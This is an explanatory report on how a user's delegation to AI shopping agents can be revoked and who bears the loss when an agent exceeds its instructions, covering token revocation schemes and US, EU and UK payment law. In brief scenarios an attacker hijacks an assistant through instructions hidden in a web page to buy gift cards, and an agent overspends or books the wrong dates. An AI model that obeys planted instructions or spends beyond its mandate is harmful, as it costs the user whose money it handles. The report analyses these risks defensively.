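A hotel can independently check the signature and expiry date on the assistant's credential. Neither changes when Ana withdraws the credential, so the hotel has to find out some other way.

The oldest method is a revocation list. The issuer publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked credentials, and the hotel downloads it and looks for the credential's number. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016), a paper on website certificates, points out that checking one certificate requires downloading an entire list, and that a chain of several may need a separate download for each. The list can also be out of date. In the system described in *zk-X509* (2026), the certificate holder supplies the list, so someone with a revoked certificate could deliberately use an older list that has not yet expired. This typically lets them keep using the certificate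 for up to 24 hours, or up to 72 with some Korean issuers.

A status list is a compact version of the same idea. Each credential contains the address of a list and a position in it, say 70,512. The hotel downloads the list and reads the bit at that position, where 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. A list for a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes before compression.

With a live status query, the hotel asks the issuer for the status of one credential. Websites have used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) for this, and OAuth has a similar query called introspection. In a variant called stapling, the holder collects a recent signed answer and attaches it to the credential, so the hotel doesn't have to ask. *PKI Safety Net* notes that a standard answer covers only one certificate, not the others in its chain.

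Ana's side also needs a way to tell the issuer. RFC 7009, an OAuth standard from 2013, defines one:

1. The app that holds a token sends it to the authorisation server's revocation address and identifies itself.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to that app.
3. The server cancels the token. If the token is a refresh token, which the app uses to obtain new access tokens, the server should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same permission.
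4. The server confirms. If it is temporarily unavailable, the app must assume that the token still works and try again.

The request to cancel a token comes from the app, so a hijacked assistant would have to ask for its own token to be cancelled. Ana therefore needs a separate way to cancel it, through her bank or the provider. The standard also doesn't provide for notifying the hotel, so a hotel that checks tokens on its own will accept this one until it expires.

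Pushed signals close that gap for services that subscribe to them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the Shared Signals Framework, which lets an issuer report that a user has ended a session or that an account has become riskier. The service that receives the message should close its own sessions and discard any saved tokens. This suits a company and its regular suppliers better than it suits Ana, because her assistant may pick a hotel that doesn't subscribe to these signals.

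The last method is to make credentials expire so quickly that nobody needs to cancel them. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) uses a travel system much like Ana's, with one coordinating agent, one for flights and one for hotels. It suggests tokens that last about five minutes. When Ana withdraws her permission, the issuer refuses the next renewal, and the hotel only has to check whether the token has expired. But an agent that runs all day needs 288 renewals, so a million such agents would send the issuer about 3,300 requests a second. If the issuer's servers fail, all those agents stop within five minutes.

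| Method | Who must be online | What the issuer learns | If something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list or status list | Nobody during the sale, if the shop has a recent copy | That a shop downloaded the list | The shop can use an old copy, at a growing risk |
| Live query | The shop and the issuer | Which shop checked which credential, and when | The shop has to refuse the sale or take the risk |
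| Stapled answer | The agent and the issuer, from time to time | That the agent asked, but not where it shops | The shop can see that the answer is missing or old |
| Token revocation (RFC 7009) | The app and the issuer | Which token to cancel | The token keeps working until a retry succeeds |
| Pushed signal | The issuer and the shop | Which shops subscribe | The shop hears nothing and carries on |
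| Short lifetime | The agent and the issuer, at each renewal | How often the agent is active | The agent stops when its token expires |

The hardest choice is what a shop should do when it can't check whether an agent's credential has been revoked. If shops accept the credential anyway, an attacker can keep using a revoked one by blocking the status service. If they all refuse it, an attack on the service or an ordinary power cut can stop everybody's payments.

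A sensible compromise is to make the check stricter when the stakes are higher. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for agents that operate computer infrastructure, rejects every high-consequence action if it can't obtain a fresh status. *Provable Authority* accepts a saved status up to a set age for low-risk payments and requires a live query for riskier ones. If the status is too old, it holds or rejects the payment. *Provable Authority* avoids promising that a withdrawal takes effect everywhere at once.

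*OpenAgenet* (2026) proposes an infrastructure for agents in which each check records where the status came from, when the checker saw it and how fresh it was. This record could later help show whether a hotel should have known that Ana had withdrawn her permission. The proposal also distinguishes suspension from revocation, so a bank could suspend the assistant's credential while it phones Ana and restore the same credential if she says everything is fine.

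### What happened to web certificates

Website certificates provide the longest record of how revocation works in practice. A certificate is evidence that a public key belongs to a website, and browsers rely on them for billions of visits a day. If a thief copies a site's secret key, the owner has the certificate revoked, and browsers are supposed to reject it.

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) used repeated scans of the whole internet and found that 8% of the certificates websites were serving had been revoked. This was an unusual period, because a serious bug called Heartbleed had exposed many secret keys the year before. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites the 8% alongside 0.3% from another 2015 study and a later estimate of 1.29% for times without a mass revocation.

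Liu, Tome and colleagues also tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Desktop browsers often didn't check for revocation, and mobile browsers never did. Google Chrome's built-in revocation list covered just 0.35% of all revocations. Checking slowed page loading, and browser makers didn't want to block a working website because a status server was slow to respond. Shops will also be tempted to skip checks on agents, since every refusal may lose them a sale.

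The web has since relied more on expiry. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules, voted to shorten certificates' maximum lifetime in stages. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, the non-profit issuer, shut down its live status service in August 2025, partly because the queries revealed which websites people visited. It now also offers certificates that last about six days.

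This is good evidence that a revocation system fails if it depends on millions of checkers who gain little from checking, but weaker evidence about how long an agent's credential should last. Six days is short for a website certificate, which only identifies the site, but it would be very long for permission to spend money.

### How much an agent can spend before it stops

A simple formula gives the most that an agent can spend between going wrong and losing its access:

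exposure = purchases per minute × value of each × (minutes to notice + minutes to spread + remaining token life)

A withdrawal takes minutes to reach the server that renews the agent's tokens. The server may have issued a new token just before the withdrawal arrives, so in the worst case the agent's token remains valid for its full lifetime after that.

Suppose a hijacked assistant makes two €50 purchases a minute. Ana notices after 5 minutes and withdraws its authority. The withdrawal reaches the server at once, but the last token stays valid for another 10 minutes. The assistant can spend 2 × €50 × 15, or €1,500, in those 15 minutes.

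| Change | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × €50 × (5 + 0 + 10) | €1,500 |
| 20 purchases a minute | 20 × €50 × (5 + 0 + 10) | €15,000 |
| €5 purchases | 2 × €5 × (5 + 0 + 10) | €150 |
| An hour to notice | 2 × €50 × (60 + 0 + 10) | €7,000 |
| 5 minutes to spread | 2 × €50 × (5 + 5 + 10) | €2,000 |
| Tokens that last 1 minute | 2 × €50 × (5 + 0 + 1) | €600 |

A live query at every purchase would stop the assistant from spending after Ana revoked its token, but she would still lose the €500 it spent before she noticed. If she were asleep for eight hours, she would lose €48,000, however good the revocation system was. A phone alert for each purchase might therefore help her more than a shorter-lived token.

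A daily revocation list would work poorly here. If the credential lasts a year and shops check a list published once a day, the withdrawal could take 24 hours to reach them, and the exposure would be €144,500.

The formula also assumes that nothing else stops the spending. If Ana's card has a total limit of €400, she can lose at most €400, even if she never notices. Unlike any method of revocation, the limit works before anyone knows about the problem.

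*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) similarly multiplies speed by token life to explain why delays that are harmless with people become dangerous with agents. In the minute before a token expires, a person who clicks once a second can make 60 unauthorised requests, while an agent that makes 100 requests a second can make 6,000. Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, proposes limiting a token by number of uses instead of by time.

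A simulation compared four strategies for an agent making 100 requests per time step:

| Strategy | Unauthorised requests after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Wait for a 60-step token to expire | 6,000 |
| Check the status when the agent uses the token | 2,400 |
| Send the withdrawal out at once, with a delay of 5 steps | 500 |
| Let each token work for 50 requests | 50 |

The last figure follows from the rule, so the simulation mainly confirms that the program worked. Limiting the purchases per token is still a good idea. If each of the assistant's tokens allowed five purchases, it could spend at most €250 after the withdrawal reached the server, however fast it bought. At 20 purchases a minute, the total exposure would fall from €15,000 to €5,250, nearly all of it from the five minutes before Ana noticed. But a slow agent could keep an unused token for months, so tokens would also need an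 expiry time. The limit also applies to each token separately, so several sub-agents could exceed it together, as they can with a budget.

### Whether the sub-agents stop too

Withdrawing the assistant's permission may also stop the booking agents, depending on how the assistant passed on its authority. If the booking agents have narrowed copies of a macaroon that only Ana's wallet can check, the wallet can reject the original macaroon's number. Every copy then fails the next time somebody presents it, and the wallet doesn't need a record of how many copies exist.

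With OAuth token exchange, withdrawing the assistant's authority cancels the booking agents' tokens only if the server recorded which tokens came from which. Otherwise, they all work until they expire. The problem is worse if the assistant narrowed a token's permissions without contacting the server and shops check the token offline, because the issuer may have no record of the sub-agents. According to Parakhin, the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls revocation across such chains "largely unsolved".

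Another design lets sub-agents keep working only while they receive regular proof that the agent above them is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier scheme of this kind, called heartbeat-bound credentials. If the assistant had to send a fresh proof every minute, stopping it would soon stop the booking agents, and then the agents below them. A short network failure would also stop them, even during legitimate work. A hijacked assistant can keep sending proofs, so somebody still has to shut it down to stop the agents below it.

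Cancelling the whole chain can also stop agents that are still needed. Suppose Ana's travel assistant and work assistant have both authorised the same booking agent, which uses a ticketing agent. Ana then withdraws the travel assistant's authorisation of the booking agent. A system that cancels everything below that link would stop the booking and ticketing agents, although her work assistant still needs both. But if the ticketing agent belongs to another company, a system that covers only the booking company would fail to stop it, even if nobody else had authorised it.

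Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the right set of agents to stop. Let reach(G) be all the agents that have authority through some unbroken chain from a person in the network G, and let e be the link that the person withdraws. The agents that should lose authority are:

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

This set contains the agents that had authority before and no longer have any route to it. In the example, neither the booking agent nor the ticketing agent is in the set. If Ana withdraws both assistants' links at once, both agents are in it. A system that calculates each withdrawal separately and then combines the results would fail to stop either agent, because each calculation finds that the other link still exists.

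Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a common toolkit for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had authority from more than one source. Their method kept the shared agent running in all 320 cases where it still had valid authority but cancelling the whole branch would have stopped it. These were test workflows, so they don't show how often real businesses share agents. The method also acts only on withdrawals that have already reached the checker, and it doesn't solve the problem of notifying other systems.

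It also assumes that one valid source of authority is enough. That is wrong if Ana suspects an attacker has taken over the booking agent, because she would then want to stop it even if someone else had also authorised it. For a private person, cancelling too much is usually a smaller mistake than cancelling too little. Ana can authorise her work assistant's booking again in a minute, but she may not get back the money a forgotten sub-agent spends. A company whose agents supply ten offices has more reason to work out exactly what to cancel.

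### Orders, transfers and keys that outlast the withdrawal

Actions that agents have started may continue even after every agent in the chain stops. Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that could easily involve Ana's hotel. An agent reserves a room and queues a message to confirm the booking later. The system then accepts a request to cancel the task, revokes the agent's token and checks that the agent's program has closed. An hour later, another computer still picks up the queued message and confirms the room.

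The solution begins by retiring Ana's permission at its source, so that nobody can issue new tokens under it. Each company involved then sets up a barrier, at the point where a purchase becomes final, that rejects anything relying on the old permission. Each company also signs a report that lists its unfinished work and the messages it has exchanged with others. If one company reports sending a message that no other company reports receiving, that message may still be on its way. The system calls the withdrawal complete only when everything matches. Otherwise, including when a company doesn't respond, it reports that work is still active or that it can't tell.

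In the tests, late actions went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the permission without setting up barriers. The barriers stopped late actions in all the other runs of this kind, including one after a restart. The method needs every company's cooperation, but the tests did not involve outside companies. If a hotel offered no way to ask about pending bookings, the result would remain "can't tell".

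An unfinished transaction can still bind the principal if the legal agent had done its part before its authority ended. In *In re Est of Eugene T Capuzzi MD* (2004), on Justia, the Michigan Supreme Court held that a third party must follow a legal agent's directive once the agent has taken all the necessary steps, even if the principal then dies. By the same logic, a hotel that accepted an order at 14:00 can hold Ana to it if she withdrew her permission at 14:05, unless the hotel's terms or consumer law allow her to cancel.

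Stopping everything instantly can also leave Ana worse off. If the assistant has bought the outbound flight but not the return, somebody has to buy the return or cancel the outbound flight while that is still free. The UNIDROIT Principles let a dismissed legal agent do what is necessary to prevent harm to the principal. The assistant can't do that if all its tokens have stopped working, so a well-designed system would probably still let it cancel orders but not place them.

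A completed transfer may be impossible to reverse. *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (EUbusiness, 2026), an interview about instant payouts, gives the example of money that arrives within ten seconds on a Sunday and that nobody can recall on Monday. Older transfers often took a day, which gave banks time to catch a mistake. An agent with access to instant transfers can therefore do lasting damage in the five minutes before Ana notices, whereas she could at least dispute a card purchase.

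A secret that the agent knows is the hardest thing to withdraw. Ana can change a password or ask her bank to replace a card, because a company decides which passwords and cards still work. But if she gave her assistant the secret key to an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet, no company can cancel that key. A copy of it works from any computer, so her only remedy is to move the money to a new wallet before the assistant or a thief takes it.

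It is much better never to give the agent such a key. In *Provable Authority*, the agent can propose a payment but never receives the keys to the account, and separate software releases each payment. Some cryptocurrency wallets run on a small program that gives the agent its own key with a spending limit and an expiry date. Ana can cancel that key with her own key, but the agent can keep paying until the network has processed the cancellation.

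## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions

Withdrawing her assistant's authority protects Ana from further purchases, but she has already paid €385 for a ticket she can't use. The fare is non-refundable. EU law lets people cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover plane tickets, so Ana calls the bank that issued her card.

### What the bank can see

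The bank asks the customer whether she made the purchase, and neither yes nor no is quite right. She explains that her software bought the ticket and got the date wrong, but the bank has almost nothing to check her explanation against.

| Record | Who holds it | Can the bank see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's spoken request | The assistant's provider | No |
| The instructions that one agent gave the other | The two providers | No |
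| The pages the booking agent read before it chose a flight | The booking company, if it kept them | No |
| The order, with the passenger, dates and fare conditions | The airline, and Ana in her email | Only if one of them sends it |
| Card number, amount, shop and time | The bank and the card network | Yes |
| A sign that an agent made the payment | The card network, if the agent's protocol sends one | Sometimes |

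The bank can try a chargeback, which lets it take the money back from the airline under the card network's rules. It must choose a reason from the network's list, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and the airline can reply with evidence. The airline has Ana's name on the ticket, her card number, her email address and an order for exactly the flights it sold. This is good evidence that nobody stole the card, but the airline would have the same evidence if Ana had clicked on the wrong weekend herself.

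A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Bankers discussed this gap in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned company that runs payment systems. A signed AP2 mandate would help only partly, because the payment half doesn't include what Ana bought, so her bank would still need the airline's half.

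The two providers hold the most useful records, but a chargeback doesn't require them to hand those records over. Card network rules bind the banks and shops that take part in a payment, but usually not a company that only supplied the software, so Ana would have to ask the providers for the logs herself, or sue.

### Debit cards in the United States

If Ana were American and had paid by debit card, her claim would depend on Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. The regulation limits what a customer can lose through an unauthorised transfer. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it, that person had no actual authority to do so, and the customer got no benefit from it. How much she can lose then depends on how soon she tells the bank:

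| When she tells the bank | Most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card or login was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the statement that shows the transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No limit on transfers made after the 60 days and before she tells the bank |

The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. If it can't, the customer doesn't have to pay beyond these limits.

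But if a customer gives someone her card, PIN or password, the definition doesn't count that person's transfers as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official interpretation, this holds even if a relative or colleague spends more than she allowed. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group of American retail banks, treats this exception as the core problem. It raises the question of whether a customer who connects an agent to her account has "provided" an access device, the regulation's term for a card, code or other means of reaching an account.

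Ana would probably lose over the wrong ticket whether the law regards her or the booking company as having started the transfer. If the agent is legally her tool, she started the transfer herself. If the booking company started it, the exception applies because she gave that company her card details. Her best reply is that she gave them to her assistant, which passed them to a company she had never heard of, but a bank would answer that she let the assistant hire others.

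A hijacked agent is a much harder case, and the sums are larger. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the assistant spends $1,500 on gift cards for him before Ana notices. The exception doesn't apply to a thief who got her card through fraud or robbery, but this attacker never had the card and only influenced software that did. A consumer lawyer would argue that the attacker started the transfer without authority and without any benefit to Ana. A bank would argue that the transfer came from an agent she had equipped with her card. If the lawyer is right and Ana reports the transfer the next day, she loses at most $50 and the bank bears the rest. If the bank is right, she loses all $1,500. The Consumer Bankers Association lists a compromised agent among the questions that the law leaves open.

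The lawyer seems to have the better argument, because the exception makes a customer responsible for someone she chose to trust, and she didn't choose the attacker. But until a court or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau settles the matter, a bank can refuse the refund and wait for the customer to sue.

### Credit cards and newer ways to pay

A different federal rule, Regulation Z, covers credit cards. It limits the customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and the card issuer has to prove that the use was authorised. The limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A bank could argue that Ana created apparent authority by giving her card to a purchasing agent.

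A customer can't claim unauthorised use if she benefited from it. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case, *Citibank v. Gifesman*, in which a man let someone else have a second card on his account for $25 a month. He lost his claim because he had profited from the arrangement, even though the person who misused the account may not have been the one he gave the card to. A bank could similarly argue that a customer who saves time or money by using an agent benefits from the arrangement as a whole. This would stretch the case quite far, since saving ten minutes of searching is different from being paid for access to an account.

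Unlike a debit card, a credit card lets Ana dispute a charge for goods or services that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. With a debit card, the money has already left her account, and the bank generally has ten business days to investigate an error, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. The credit card right would help if her agent ordered the correct shoes and the shop sent a different pair. It doesn't help with the ticket, because the airline is ready to fly her to Lisbon on the dates it agreed with her agent.

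The card networks go further than the law and promise that cardholders lose nothing to unauthorised use. Shops ultimately pay for this through the fees on each sale. The promise covers only unauthorised purchases, so it doesn't resolve Ana's dispute.

An agent may also choose a way to pay that has none of these protections. Stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, can be cheaper for shops to accept than cards, and an agent told to find the lowest price might use them to get a discount. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that federal protections may not cover some crypto payments. The warning is sound, though the association's members earn money from cards. A customer who saves $4 on a $400 purchase this way might not realise that she has given up the right to dispute it.

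### Consent and authentication in Europe

Ana's actual bank is European, so the EU's second payment services directive applies. A payment is authorised only if she consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, the bank has to show that the payment was authenticated and correctly recorded. A record that somebody used her card isn't necessarily enough to prove she consented.

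If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must refund the customer by the end of the next business day, unless it has reason to suspect her of fraud and reports this to the authorities. She may have to bear up to €50 if her card was lost or stolen, and she bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent in keeping her password or card safe. It is unclear whether typing a bank password into an unlicensed agent counts as gross negligence. A bank that had explicitly warned her against it would have a reasonable argument that it does.

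The directive also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer has to prove her identity with two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For an online purchase, her approval must also be tied to the exact amount and payee. If Ana approved the ticket in her banking app, she saw the airline's name and €385 but no date, because the rule doesn't require one. The authentication therefore strengthens the bank's case against her without giving her a chance to catch the mistake.

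If the bank skipped strong authentication, Ana bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. Banks therefore have a strong reason to require it, but Ana can't authenticate a payment her agent makes while she is asleep. She could instead authenticate once, when she sets up a mandate, and the shop could then start later payments under it. Hotels already charge guests for a missed night this way.

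She would then have eight weeks to reclaim a payment that the shop started, even an authorised one, if her mandate hadn't stated the exact amount and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. A €2,000 ticket would probably qualify. The €385 ticket wouldn't, even though it was for a weekend she didn't expect, because she expected to pay up to €400.

The directive's most promising idea for agents is its treatment of payments made through a licensed outside firm. If Ana says that such a payment was unauthorised, her bank still refunds her first. The outside firm then has to prove that its own part of the process worked, and if it was at fault, it must immediately compensate the bank. Ana therefore deals only with her bank, while the two firms argue about the cause. Most companies that provide agents don't have this kind of licence, and the arrangement doesn't cover an agent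 that enters a card number on a shop's page.

In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state. Because there is a transition period, the old directive still governs Ana's claim. Under the agreement, banks will have to refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank. An online platform that leaves up fraudulent content after learning about it will have to repay the banks that refunded the victims. The platform rule is a useful precedent for making a technology company share a payment loss, but neither change would cover Ana's loss, because both concern fraud and nobody defrauded her.

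### The bank terms of autumn 2026

Where the law allows, a bank can try to use its contract to settle who bears the loss. Wells Fargo did so on 24 November 2026 in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, which said the bank "may" treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Customers accepted the new terms by continuing to use the service.

*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new Section 15 of the bank's contract, under which an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank doesn't verify them further or monitor what agents do, even when somebody has manipulated an agent's inputs. Customers must supervise their agents and make sure their instructions are accurate and complete. The definition of an agent includes software with no autonomy, so it might cover a scheduled bookkeeping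 script.

The customer must also withdraw an agent's access in time, keep evidence that she did, and show it to the bank if asked. Until she notifies the bank, she remains responsible for what the agent does, even if she believed she had cut it off. Ana could keep a screenshot of the assistant's settings or an email from its provider, but neither would be enough unless she also notified the bank, preferably in writing. Notifying the bank would be wise under Regulation E too, because the exception for people she gave her card to ends only when she does so.

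Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for delegates, the people, such as accountants, whom a customer appoints to use an account. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treated a delegate's transactions as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". The bank could fairly say that it has only extended an old principle to software.

The comparison is weaker when an agent logs in with Ana's own password, because the agent can then do everything she can. A delegate gets a separate username and password, and the customer can limit that person to viewing the account. According to the summary of the Clearing House panel, a shopping task could similarly give software more access to an account than the purchase requires. If banks offered agents separate, limited logins too, it would be much fairer to hold customers responsible for how they set the limits.

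Wells Fargo also reserves the right to block certain agents or require customers to register them. According to its summary, customers are responsible when someone they gave account access uses the bank's own AI tools. The May agreement sent most disputes to arbitration and barred class actions, and the bank doesn't list either term among its November changes. A customer who loses $400 would therefore probably have to pursue a claim alone.

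Other banks have moved in the same direction. Citi changed its terms the week before Wells Fargo's took effect and now treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even after a hack (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean news report). By then, PNC and Citizens had joined JPMorgan and Bank of America, both of which, Faisal reports, have told customers that they are responsible for what agents do with their logins.

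Several of these banks were blocking outside agents in October, so their policy is to keep agents out where possible and make the customer pay if one gets in. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, says customers bear the loss because sharing a password shifts liability to them under Regulation E. He adds that some of the blocking banks are helping to design an official way in for Meta's agent. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that the banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. A bank that makes outside agents risky for customers also makes its own assistant more attractive. This doesn't prove that was the banks' motive, but competition authorities would have reason to look at it.

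### Whether the terms will hold

Faisal points out that Wells Fargo's liability clauses apply "subject to applicable law or regulation". Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, neither an agreement nor a consumer's carelessness can make the consumer bear more of the loss from an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. If a court decides that a hijacked agent's payment is unauthorised, the contract can't redefine it as authorised.

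The terms may change less for consumers than the headlines suggest. Ana would probably have to pay for the wrong weekend with or without Section 15. The terms matter most for businesses and in disputes that the law hasn't settled, such as the hijacked assistant. Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts, as Wells Fargo states plainly, so a small company whose agent paid a false $20,000 invoice would have far weaker grounds for a dispute than Ana. The terms may also work simply because customers believe them and never complain.

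State authorities have begun to examine who bears these losses. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' policies on liability for agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. An examination isn't a finding that the banks broke the law. But state rules against unfair business practices don't require an exact definition of "unauthorised", so a state may be able to act before the courts settle what the term means under Regulation E.

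*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the federal banking agencies had kept agentic AI outside their guidance that year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association had predicted that immediate federal action was unlikely and suggested that the industry write its own rules for developers, shops and banks. Lawyers cited in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect court cases over agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

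### The British approach

The UK kept the EU's payment rules in its own law after Brexit, so Ana would face much the same questions about consent and authentication there. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have also had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. This wouldn't cover Ana's ticket, because she paid by card and the airline didn't defraud her.

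The scheme might not cover a deceived agent either. It covers people whom a fraudster has deceived, but a fraudster who targets an agent deceives the software, and Ana may know nothing about it. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects that the scheme will need to be extended to agents manipulated through hidden instructions or false product listings. It also notes that an agent can't supply its user's fingerprint, and suggests that regulators might let the user authenticate once and give the agent a token limited in time and scope.

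British regulators addressed personal agents three times within four weeks:

- On 30 October, the DRCF's four members published a joint statement. They are the regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) covers their current work and how existing law applies to personal agents.
- On 16 November, the same regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers. In the letter, DRCF (2026) described their joint work and set out what they expect of companies that bring these agents to market.
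- On 24 November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) followed with expectations of its own. FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

The last point matters because a company that only supplies an assistant may not need an FCA licence. Naming such companies warns them, but an expectation protects customers less than a right to a refund would. The regulators' earlier position also makes new rules less likely. The FCA had said it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade association, had warned against introducing new rules too early.

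Existing rules hold firms responsible for what their agents do. The March paper by the DRCF also divides the work of preventing mistakes among firms. The company that makes the model should provide monitoring and emergency controls, the company that builds a system on it should adapt those controls, and the business that uses the system should keep watching it. This would help Ana if the airline's own agent had confused the dates, but it helps less when the mistake comes from an agent acting for a consumer, because there may be no regulated firm using that agent.

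Regulators can hardly assign a loss without knowing whose agent made the payment and what it was allowed to do. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, looked at this problem in 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), it describes a shift from AI that helps people act to AI that acts for them. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that the review calls for one identity for the person who gives the authority and a separate "Agent ID" that shows who is acting, for whom and with what authority. The UK doesn't yet define agent identity, and the review doesn't propose a way to define it. A framework for identity and delegated authority would have to start with that definition.

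A paper on agents in payments, co-written by the FCA's head of innovation, poses five questions for a "know your agent" (KYA) framework, according to Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith. The last is "Where does liability sit?", which the industry's versions of KYA tend to leave out. In a speech quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, a regulator said that settling disputes and assigning liability are among the biggest open issues, and that having a human check every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

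### Who can prevent the mistake, and who can pay

If the law could assign the loss to anyone, a sensible starting point would be whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accidents in the 1960s. Someone who bears a loss has a reason to prevent it, so assigning it to the person whose precautions cost least saves money overall, but only if that person can pay for the loss.

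An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A booking company handles two million bookings a year, and one in 500 is for the wrong date. That makes 4,000 useless tickets, which cost €1.54 million at €385 each. The company could add a step that compares the dates in the order with the customer's request. It would cost €200,000 a year and catch three-quarters of the errors, preventing €1.155 million in losses.

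Customers could catch the same errors by spending a minute checking each booking. If their time is worth €12 an hour, that costs €0.20 per booking, or €400,000 in total, and having to check removes part of the reason for using an agent. The company's check is cheaper, at €200,000. But if customers bear the losses, the company pays for the check and gets none of the €1.155 million back, except through a better reputation.

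Banks argue in their terms that the customer should bear the loss because she chose the agent, she gets the benefit, and only she knows what she wanted. The law of agency would treat her in much the same way if she had hired Rui. Making her pay also discourages careless instructions and false complaints. The rule works well for mistakes she could have caught, such as approving a clearly displayed wrong date, but badly for faults inside the software, which she can neither inspect nor repair. The €385 may also be a large part of what she has left at the end of the month, while it is trivial for most of the companies involved.

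A New York enforcement attorney on the Clearing House panel argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The example above supports this, as does the fact that the provider holds the record of Ana's request. The provider can easily prove that she asked for the wrong weekend, if she did, but she usually can't prove that she asked for the right one. The rule would be hardest to apply when two providers blame each other or when the provider is a small start-up without money. Providers might also respond by asking users to confirm every detail, which would make using the agent as slow as booking the flight themselves.

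Few customers could currently make a provider pay. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many would bring small claims, because legal fees can exceed the loss and most online services' contracts require arbitration and bar class actions. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as a useless ticket.

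Banks can afford to cover these losses, and they already have staff and procedures for refunds. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the 1978 law behind Regulation E with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Most people may need a similar guarantee before they trust agents with money. The extension of the British scheme that Pinsent Masons expects would put part of the loss on banks, at least when somebody has manipulated an agent. But Ana's bank couldn't have known that she wanted a different weekend. If it had to pay for mistakes it can't see, its cheapest precaution would be to block agents altogether, as several American banks have begun to do.

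Nobody on the panel or in the regulators' papers seems to argue that shops should pay for an agent's honest mistake, but chargebacks could easily produce that result. A bank that wants to keep a customer may take the money from the airline and let the airline object. A shop should bear the loss if it plants a higher spending limit in its product description or ignores dates in a signed mandate, but an airline that sold exactly what the order described did nothing wrong.

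Sellers can also make mistakes cheaper. An airline that gets a seat back months before the flight can usually sell it again, so a quick cancellation costs it far less than €385. American rules have long required airlines to let customers who book directly at least a week before the flight either cancel within 24 hours or hold the fare for that long without paying. Under such a rule, Ana could have cancelled as soon as she read the confirmation email, and nobody would have had to decide whose fault it was. Extending a short cancellation right to purchases by agents would be a small reform with a large effect, although it wouldn't work for tickets to a concert that night or a meal already on its way.

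The remaining option is to spread the loss through insurance or a shared fund. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, backed by a fund for damage that no policy covered. In the example, a contribution of €0.77 per booking would cover every useless ticket, before administrative costs. With the date check, the contribution would fall to about €0.19, and the check would cost another €0.10. A fund that charged every provider the same amount would remove the reason to add the check, so contributions would have to depend on each provider's record.

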